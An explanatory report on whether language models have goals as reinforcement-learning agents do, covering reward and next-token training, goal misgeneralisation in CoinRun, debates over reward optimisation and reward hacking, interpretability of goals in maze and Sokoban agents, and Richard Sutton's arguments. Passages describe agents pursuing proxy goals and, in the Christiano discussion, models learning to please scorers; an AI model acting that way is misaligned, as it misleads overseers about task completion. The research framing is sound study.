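# Whether language models have goals as reinforcement-learning agents do, and what that means for finishing tasks

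## What a goal is in reinforcement learning, and how language models are trained

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Engineers have used it to make programs play chess, balance poles and steer robots. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The word "goal" has a definition in reinforcement learning because somebody writes down the score before training begins. Researchers have not agreed on such a definition for language models, and some doubt that the word applies to them at all. This matters in practice because people now give these models whole jobs, such as repairing a piece of software, and what a model works towards, if anything, can affect whether the job turns out as the person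 intended.

### Reward, return and policy

The program that acts is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. At each step $t$, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state* $S_t$, and picks an *action* $A_t$. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward* $R_{t+1}$. For a robot that collects empty cans, the state might be the charge left in its battery, the actions might be to search, wait or recharge, and the reward might be 1 for each can it collects. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and training changes this policy but not the environment.

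The latest reward is a poor guide by itself, since a good move may pay off only much later. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount*. At 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later keeps nine tenths of its worth. Training pushes the policy towards the highest expected return,

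$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all the runs that the policy could produce, with chance included.

For example, an agent might be in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C from left to right, with an exit beyond C. It can step left or right, and a step left from A hits the wall and leaves it in A. Stepping right from C earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step earns 0, and the discount is 0.9. The *value* of a cell is the expected return from that cell onwards, which is easiest to calculate backwards from the exit. If the agent always steps right, C is worth 1. B is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the step from B earns nothing and leads to C. In the same way, A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

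| Cell | Always step right | Step left once, then always right | Toss a coin at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.52 |
| C | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Stepping left lowers the return from every cell, so the best action is always "right". The last column shows that a cell's value also depends on the policy, since the same cell is worth less to an agent that wanders.

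The discount makes a faster exit score higher. If it is set to 1, the coin-tosser, who also leaves the corridor eventually, scores exactly as well as the agent that walks straight out. With neither a discount below 1 nor a small penalty for each step, the reward does not favor speed, even if the designer wanted it. Chess programmers face a similar choice when they decide whether to reward captured pieces, because a program can capture many pieces and still lose. Reinforcement-learning researchers often assume that any goal can be expressed as a reward to add up over time. They call this the reward hypothesis, though not everyone in the field accepts it. Even where it holds, somebody still has to find the right reward.

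The finished policy in the corridor is a table with three entries, all of them "right". Nothing in the table represents the exit. Reward shaped the entries during training, but the agent would still walk right if the exit stopped giving reward afterwards. "The agent maximises reward" therefore describes the training and doesn't establish what the trained policy pursues. Some agents have learned a goal that differs from the reward used to train them.

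### Predicting the next token

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour, written $\theta$ below) to make this quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible over a large body of text:

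$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the token that came next in the text. The loss is low when the model gave that token a high probability.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Their model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. In the first case, training adjusts the weights slightly to make "all" more likely after these words, and if its probability rose to 0.9, the loss would fall to about 0.11. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the word that came next, so true and false sentences in the training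 text affect the weights in the same way.

In pretraining, the model's guess never affects the text it is given next. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the procedure discards the guess and puts the correct word in its place before the model predicts again. If the model favoured "the" after "thanks for", it still goes on from "thanks for all". In the corridor, by contrast, a wrong step puts the agent in a worse cell, and it has to find its way from there.

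A model trained this way learns about more than word order. Knowing arithmetic helps it predict the end of "The square root of 4 is", and Jurafsky and Martin give similar examples about flowers, who wrote a book, and the stereotype that professors are men. Pretraining teaches the model a great deal about what people know, want and do, since people write about all of it, but it doesn't reward the model for bringing any of it about.

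### From text predictor to assistant and agent

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which is awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, notes that a base model continues a prompt instead of answering it. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since questions often come in lists. *Post-training* is everything developers do to change this behavior. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. Only the texts differ from pretraining, since the model is still trained with the next-token loss.

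Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the stage at which a reward comes in. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

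$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

When the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts that people will prefer that answer in about 73 per cent of comparisons. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is therefore a fallible estimate of what people would approve of.

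For some tasks nobody needs to estimate. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a test suite on a piece of code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks directly, and according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it has become the dominant way to post-train models for reasoning. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems for this kind of training, sets out how a language model fits the older scheme. Each token is an action. The state is the text so far, and a new state is the same text with one more token at the end. Training maximises

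$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[r(x, y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the model's whole answer, and $r$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The language model has become a policy in the strict sense, with a reward at the end of the corridor.

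Yet reward alone could hardly have produced this policy. A widely used training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If one of four attempts passes and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. The algorithm rescales these differences, then makes the successful attempt's tokens more likely and the other attempts' tokens less likely. If all four fail, every difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a critical weakness. A network that produced tokens at random would practically never write a working program, so it would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining enables the model to succeed occasionally, and reward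 can then make those successes more frequent.

This is why today's models are hybrids. One set of weights holds both what the model learned by predicting human text and what it learned by being right or wrong, in proportions that differ from model to model. The penalty for moving keeps the two close together. Treating such a model purely as a text predictor, or as a larger version of the corridor agent, leaves out part of its training.

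The checks also cover tasks with several steps. One check listed in *What Broke & Why* is whether an agent found the fact it was looking for. A *language-model agent* is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, another program runs it, the output is added to the text, and the model writes again. Here a bad early step does leave the model in a worse position, as in the corridor, and training on the final outcome covers the whole chain of steps.

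### How a prompt sets the task

The designer would have to move the reward and retrain the corridor agent to make it go to the left end, whereas a language-model agent can get a new task from a single sentence. Jurafsky and Martin describe the *system prompt*, a text that the operator silently places before the user's words to define the model's task or role. One of their examples turns a general model into a grammar checker. The prompt leaves the weights unchanged but changes the context, and therefore the *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes that context.

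Reinforcement learning has a similar arrangement, in which a single agent is trained for many goals by receiving the goal as an extra input. The corridor agent, for example, would receive "left" or "right" along with its position. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set goals for themselves, defines a goal in this setting as a pair $(z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. A prompt supplies the description. During training, a test suite or a reward model supplies something like the measure of progress, but a user who types a request normally supplies none, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about what would count as success.

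When someone gives a model a job, three things can therefore differ. The *given goal* is the one in the instructions. The *specification* is the whole written statement of the task, including any tests or reward that score it. The *ultimate goal* is what the user wants the task to achieve, written down or not. Someone who asks for code that passes the tests nearly always wants code that works, but the tests may check only part of what the code should do.

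### Four meanings of "the system has a goal"

Much of the disagreement about language models comes from using one phrase for four different claims. This report checks each case, from a game-playing agent to the coding agents of 2026, against all four, since one claim can easily be true of a system while another is false.

The weakest claim is that the system was *trained on an objective*. This is true of the corridor agent, and of a base model if lowering a loss counts as an objective. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, denies that predicting tokens is a goal in any serious sense. But even when the training objective is undisputed, we know only what shaped the system, not what it will do in situations it wasn't trained on.

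A second claim is that *a goal predicts well what the system does*. If we suppose that the corridor agent is heading for the exit, we can predict every move it makes. But we can predict the same moves by supposing that it always goes right. We can tell the two apart only by changing the corridor, for example by putting the exit on the left. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from difficulties of this kind that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that it indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. That seems right as far as it goes, but a prediction made from a supposed goal can still fail, and someone who has delegated a task has good reason to care whether it does.

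Another claim is that something inside the system represents the goal and that this representation causes the system's actions. The three-entry table contains no such representation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. The paper's clear example is PlaNet, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to compare possible courses of action before taking one. The paper called it an open question whether agents without such a separate model, including ordinary language models, plan in this way, but it pointed to small transformers (the type of network that most language models use) in which researchers had found an internal objective and a simple procedure for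 optimising it. The weaker requirement, a representation that steers behaviour with or without planning, is easier to test. An experimenter has to find the representation and then show that altering it changes what the system does, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

The strongest claim is that the goal is *the system's own*. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) separates external goals, which come from the tasks a user requests, from internal goals, which the system generates. This distinction is useful but does not settle ownership, because the paper says internal goals typically derive from criteria the developers set or arise as steps towards some larger goal. A coding agent that decides to install a missing library has generated a goal, but only to carry out someone else's request. An outside origin does not rule out ownership either, since the corridor agent's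 goal came from its designer, and people get many of their aims from their upbringing. A better test is whether the goal persists, meaning that the system pursues it across different tasks, when no instruction mentions it, and even when the instructions call for something else. Such a goal does not in itself benefit the user. Someone who wants a program repaired may be better served by an agent that fully adopts the user's goal and has none of its own.

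## A game-playing agent that learned the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the character starts at the left of a level, has to get past lava and monsters, and wins by reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used the game for the first experimental demonstration of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal.

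The agent, a neural network whose only input was the pixels on the screen, received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with different layouts, so memorising a sequence of moves would not have helped. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still cleared the obstacles, but it generally went past the coin and on to the end of the level.

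Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. That figure means little by itself, because the coin often lies on the way to the right. A program that only moved and jumped rightwards at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's 3.63-point advantage could easily come from dodging monsters better. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Anyone who saw only the 59 per cent might have concluded that the agent sought the coin but played badly, and given it more of the same training.

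To test whether the agent was heading for the wall where the coin used to lie, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The network's second output, the *critic*, estimates the return and guides training. Its estimates were highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. The same reward had thus produced a policy that headed right regardless of the coin and a critic that gave its highest estimates near the wall.

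"Heading right" might still be a habit and not a goal, which is the doubt that the corridor agent raised. The researchers' formal definition addresses it by comparing two explanations of a run $\tau$. One supposes that the system acts to gain some reward $R$, and averages over many candidate rewards. The other supposes that it follows a fixed rule $d$ from what it observes to what it does, and averages over many such rules:

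$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight each candidate has before anyone sees the run. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is still the larger of the two on average. The researchers tested this on constructed paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led to the goal's old position, $-\log p$ was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the fixed-rule explanation, which favours a goal by a factor in the millions. For paths that wandered at random away from a memorised route, the values were 72 and 69, which favours the fixed rule. The calculation soon becomes too large for richer environments, and the researchers did not do it for CoinRun. The less formal evidence for a goal there is that the agent had to jump in different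 places in every level to keep moving right.

### Why the reward did not settle the goal

The simplest algorithm of the kind that trained this agent changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each action in proportion to

$$G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t).$$

The gradient is the change in the weights that would make the chosen action more likely, and the return $G_t$ sets the size of the change. The formula depends on what the agent observed, what it did and how much reward followed, but not on what the reward was for. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions and the same return, so training can strengthen either, and it will tend to strengthen the one the network learns more easily.

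The substitute goal can also be a step towards the intended one. In another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

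More varied training helps if it varies the right thing. The 100,000 CoinRun levels differed in almost everything except the position of the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of them greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent seek them anywhere. But a designer has to suspect that the agent could confuse the coin with its position before adding levels that separate the two. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training an agent to minimise its worst regret across levels, which requires less foresight. Regret is the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when an agent is trained for high average return, because it can neglect a rare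 type of level, but not when it is trained to minimise its worst regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the policy that the theory describes.

Researchers have since begun to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent pairs of objects that it had never had to choose between. They gave each object a single score, fitted to some of the pairs, and the scores predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90 per cent of the other pairs. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked, so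 the last reward an agent trained on is a poor guide to what it pursues. When the two training objects shared a feature, swapping the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Shape usually counted for more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had seen the reverse in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so which feature counts for more probably depends on the network and the objects.

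### Do agents pursue reward itself?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents that primarily value reward. This gives a reason to doubt that an agent that misses the coin is pursuing reward and is mistaken about where it comes from. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for spotting rubbish, grabbing it and dropping it in the bin. The robot may later work out what the button does, but Turner sees no reason to expect it to press the button itself, because its training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button.

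Turner accepts that training selects for high reward, but points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish in the bin. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest return, but he argues that they assume far more exploration than any real agent can do. People, for example, do not become addicted to drugs they have never tried, however rewarding the drugs would be. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to methods that, like the formula above, adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment.

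Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments under the essay. He wrote that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task, so training will favour it. This matters only when the actions that earn the most reward differ from those that best complete the task, but another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, noted that they may differ almost all the time. When people score the answers, an agent can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the scorers will like. Steve Byrnes, partly in Turner's defence, replied that training need not arrive at the highest-scoring policy. An agent that already values the task may avoid the experiences that would teach it to value reward, and other pressures in training can favour a policy that scores slightly lower. He would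 have softened Turner's claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* maximise reward.

The CoinRun result partly supports Turner, since the agent learned to pursue something that had only accompanied reward. It doesn't settle his disagreement with Christiano, whose objection concerns systems that understand how they are scored, because nothing suggests that the CoinRun agent had any concept of a score. Turner's argument also doesn't cover some agents, such as PlaNet, which plans by predicted reward. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner accepts in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that language models are a harder case for his argument, because they have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

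### Finding the goal inside the network

The experiments so far don't show whether anything inside an agent represents its goal and steers its actions. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such a representation in an agent that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork between the two routes, predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The researchers concluded that the agent had at least two goals and that the maze determined which one it followed.

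About halfway through the network there are 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. Eleven of them were active where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in these eleven channels with those from a different maze, a technique called *activation patching*. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations in the 128 channels to a high value often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching spot in the maze. But the researchers couldn't send it to every spot, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that they hadn't found.

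Later work extended this to agents that receive their goal as an input. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), researchers changed an agent's internal representation of one region to match that of the goal, and the agent often detoured through the region on its way to the real goal. When they gave a room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent went around it.

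An agent can know where the cheese is without planning a route to it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planner or model of the game, but it ran three internal rounds of computation, or *ticks*, before each move.

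The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from activations, to recover two concepts for every square of the board. One was whether the agent would step onto the square again, and from which direction. The other was whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. The board doesn't show these future moves, and probes given only the board did far worse than probes given the agent's activations. Together, the predictions for all squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

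The routes grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the agent dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the plan read by the probes increasingly matched its later moves. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from such pauses only once these two concepts were well formed.

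To check that the agent used the plans, the researchers edited them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. For each possible answer, a probe has a vector that pushes the network towards that answer when added to a square's activations. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction of movement at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

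| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The boxes still ended up on the targets in every successful case, so these edits changed the plan but not the goal. The maze edits changed the goal itself by moving the place the agent was heading for.

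Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed another network of the same design and read the plan directly from individual channels, without a probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements produced the chosen alternative move in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent when editing through a probe. They attribute this to the probe also relying on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A failed edit may therefore reflect a poor probe, and doesn't prove that the network ignores the information.

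Taufeeque and colleagues also found a small difference between the reward and what the network had learned to value. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, but the channels that hold the plan do not record the length of a route. The agent prefers short routes because plans grow only a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects box and target first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. In ordinary levels the difference is harmless, and nobody would notice it from the agent's play.

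Reinforcement-learning agents can therefore have goals in a fairly strong sense. A goal can predict what they do in new situations and persist when it no longer earns reward, as "go right" did. In the maze and Sokoban agents, a representation of the target or the route also steers behaviour. The experiments that showed this set a standard for other systems. Experimenters must be able to read out a goal or plan and edit it, and the edit must change behaviour in the predicted way more often than an arbitrary edit does. In language models, reading out a goal has so far been easier than changing behaviour by editing it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) could read a goal's approximate location from a model's activations, but patching a single layer did not change the model's actions.

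## Richard Sutton's argument that language models have no goals

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but its training at least connected what it did to what happened next. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks that language models lack even this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, interviewed him in September 2025, and Sutton said that large language models have no goal and are therefore the wrong place to start building intelligent machines. Put in order, his argument runs roughly as follows:

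1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so a system without goals is not intelligent.
2. A goal concerns changing the world.
3. Predicting tokens does not influence which tokens come.
4. So predicting tokens is not a goal.
5. Without a goal, nothing makes one output better than another, so there is no right thing to say.
6. If there is no right thing to say, nothing that happens in a conversation can show the model that it was wrong, so it has nothing to learn from.

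To conclude from line 4 that language models have no goal, Sutton also needs the premise that predicting tokens is the only goal they could have. He never argues for this premise, and he hardly had to, because Patel answered "Next token prediction" when Sutton asked him what the goal was.

Patel then pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seem to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it involves working out what follows from known rules, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn what its actions do. He conceded that models can have a goal in mathematics, saying "they are in some way given that goal to find the proof". Known rules explain why a model can work towards a proof without first learning how the world behaves, but they don't explain why "find the proof"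 counts as a goal and "repair this program" does not. Sutton's distinction is about what a system must learn to reach a goal, and a system can have a goal that it is bad at reaching.

### Testing the steps

Sutton takes his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, and combines it with the reward hypothesis, the idea that reward can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) traces that hypothesis to Sutton. In a conversation on AIhub, he called reward a modern way to formulate a goal. By that standard, a language model gains a possible goal as soon as developers train it on a reward.

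Sutton has also proposed a looser test. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, Sutton wrote in 2016 that a goal-seeking system is one that we understand better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. For example, someone living in a house understands the thermostat best as trying to keep the rooms warm, while the technician repairing it understands it better through its parts. Sutton gave the same definition in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020). A coding agent easily meets this definition, because its user can predict much of what it will do from the request "make this test pass" and practically nothing from its billions of weights. Sutton therefore set a stricter standard for having a goal in the interview than in his own definition.

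Sutton's premise that a goal must concern changing the world is too strong as he stated it, because people also have goals of knowing things. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse has a goal without influencing the moon, and Sutton himself told Patel that an agent's reward should include a part for understanding its environment better. The premise does point to a real difference, though. An agent rewarded for understanding can act on its curiosity, for instance by looking behind a door, whereas a model in pretraining cannot choose which text it reads next.

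The claim that predictions don't influence the tokens is true of pretraining, where the correct word replaces the model's guess, but not of a model in use, because every word it writes becomes part of the text it continues. The philosopher Patrick Butlin had already considered this case in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) and reached much the same conclusion as Sutton. Butlin counts a system as an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to later. A model trained only to predict the next word could not have learned this, since its outputs in training didn't affect the text that followed. When it later writes a long text, its choice of word does affect what follows, but it was never trained to choose words for that reason.

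This criterion depends on a system's history. Butlin accepts that a reinforcement-learning agent would therefore count as an agent while a copy trained on examples with correct answers would not, even if the two behaved identically. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants a task finished, since a base model that imitates each step a person takes to book a flight may well book the flight. Butlin says, though, that he intends his account to identify which standards apply to a system, not to describe goal-directed behaviour in the sense that psychologists use for animals.

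Pretraining does supply a right answer, the token that came next, although Sutton argues that there is no right thing for a language model to say. He objects that this token shows what a person said, not what happened in the world. But much of the training text records both, such as programs followed by their output and experiments followed by their results. To predict a program's output, a model has to get right what the computer did. It still cannot try a different program and see what happens, which is the kind of learning Sutton cares about.

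### What training on outcomes changes

Butlin argues that a language model can produce words for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affect its later inputs during training and it has a way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs. Reinforcement learning on outcomes meets both conditions. When a model solves a mathematics problem, training strengthens hundreds of lines of reasoning that earned no reward themselves, because they led to the right answer. If the model can also run a program and read the error message, it gets a response from something other than a person's writing.

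Developers now also use this training outside mathematics. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Sutton's conclusion therefore holds for base models, if a goal has to come from training on consequences, but it fails for the models people now use for work.

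His remarks on generalisation are more convincing. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, finds a solution to the problems in training. Sutton told Patel that when several solutions exist, nothing in the procedure favours the one that works well on new cases. In CoinRun, for example, "get the coin" and "go right" solved the training levels equally well. Patel answered that coding agents, which can meet a specification in many ways, have been getting better at choosing designs that developers like. Sutton credited people, who adjust a system until it generalises. If he is right, reinforcement learning can give a language model a goal without ensuring that it is the intended one, and developers can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices.

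### Whether imitation is reinforcement learning with a short horizon

During the interview, Patel suggested that next-token prediction is "very short-horizon RL". A week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he stated outright that imitation learning is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses the next token and receives a reward proportional to how well it predicted the true one.

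The mathematics partly bears him out. Suppose the model picks a token $a$ at random according to its own probabilities, and receives a reward of 1 if $a$ is the token $w^*$ that came next in the text, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over its possible picks, the simplest reinforcement-learning update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta}\big[r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a)\big] = p_\theta(w^*)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^*).$$

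Next-token training moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^*)$. For a single example, the average reinforcement-learning update has the same direction but is scaled by $p_\theta(w^*)$. If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.08, that update is 8 per cent of the size of the next-token update. It is smaller because a learner that only finds out whether its guess was right has to guess the right token by chance, while next-token training provides the right token every time.

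The two methods can also train a model to behave differently. Suppose "all" follows "thanks for" in 60 per cent of texts and "the" follows in the other 40. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but a learner rewarded for matches does best if it always picks "all". We could remove this difference by making the reward the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. But then the reward no longer depends on which token the model picks, and is only the ordinary loss with its sign reversed.

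The equivalence therefore depends on how one writes the formula, and it doesn't refute Sutton's argument. When an episode lasts one token, there are no later steps for that token to affect. Butlin discusses the standard example of such learning, the multi-armed bandit, in which a program learns which of several levers gives the most reward and pulling a lever never changes the situation. He concludes that such programs are not generally agents, even though they learn from reward.

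Patel has a better argument that doesn't need the equivalence. He says the question is whether imitation helps a model start learning from real outcomes. It plainly does, because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes and pretraining makes them possible. He points to AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go before it surpassed human players. AlphaZero used no human games and was stronger still, but that did not make AlphaGo a failure. Sutton agreed in the interview that starting from human knowledge need not do harm, but he said that in practice it always has, because researchers become attached to that knowledge and methods that scale better overtake theirs. Sutton's reply is a forecast about which research will succeed, and it could come true even if today's models have goals.

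### Having a goal and learning on the job

Sutton also objects that language models stop learning once their training ends, and in the interview he did not separate this objection from his claim that they have no goals. When Patel pointed out that a model can predict a user's reply if asked, Sutton said that this was not a prediction in a substantive sense, because the model would not change if the reply turned out differently. That is an objection to fixed weights, but the Sokoban agent's weights were also fixed while researchers studied it, and it still formed plans to get boxes onto targets. Butlin argues that a reinforcement-learning system remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because its past learning still explains what it does. Conversely, a program that updated its weights on every new page of text would keep learning without trying to bring anything about.

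By 2026 Sutton was criticising language models for not learning while in use. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a conversation with the two founders of Oak Lab, he objected that "the weights never change" while a model is talking to people. He still described having a goal as a central part of the mind, but he did not repeat that language models have none. Javed, his former student, said that developers could do as much pretraining and post-training as they liked, provided the model went on learning afterwards. Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that fluent use of language makes up 20 per cent or a quarter of intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier premise that a system without goals has no intelligence, unless he meant that language is one ingredient among several. The change is probably one of emphasis, since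 Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk Sutton gave the month before the first interview, already put agents that learn continually first in its list of what AI needs.

The two complaints imply different failures on a delegated task. An agent without a goal would drift from the job or abandon it, while an agent that has a goal but cannot learn might pursue it well and still make the same mistake for the same client every week. Sutton told Patel that no training could cover in advance what particular people like, as opposed to what average people like, and written requests often leave out those individual preferences. Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed for Sequoia Capital, brought up Cursor, a programming tool whose suggestion model learns from use. Javed replied that, as far as he understood, it learns in batches collected from many people, so a single user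 cannot easily teach it something specific.

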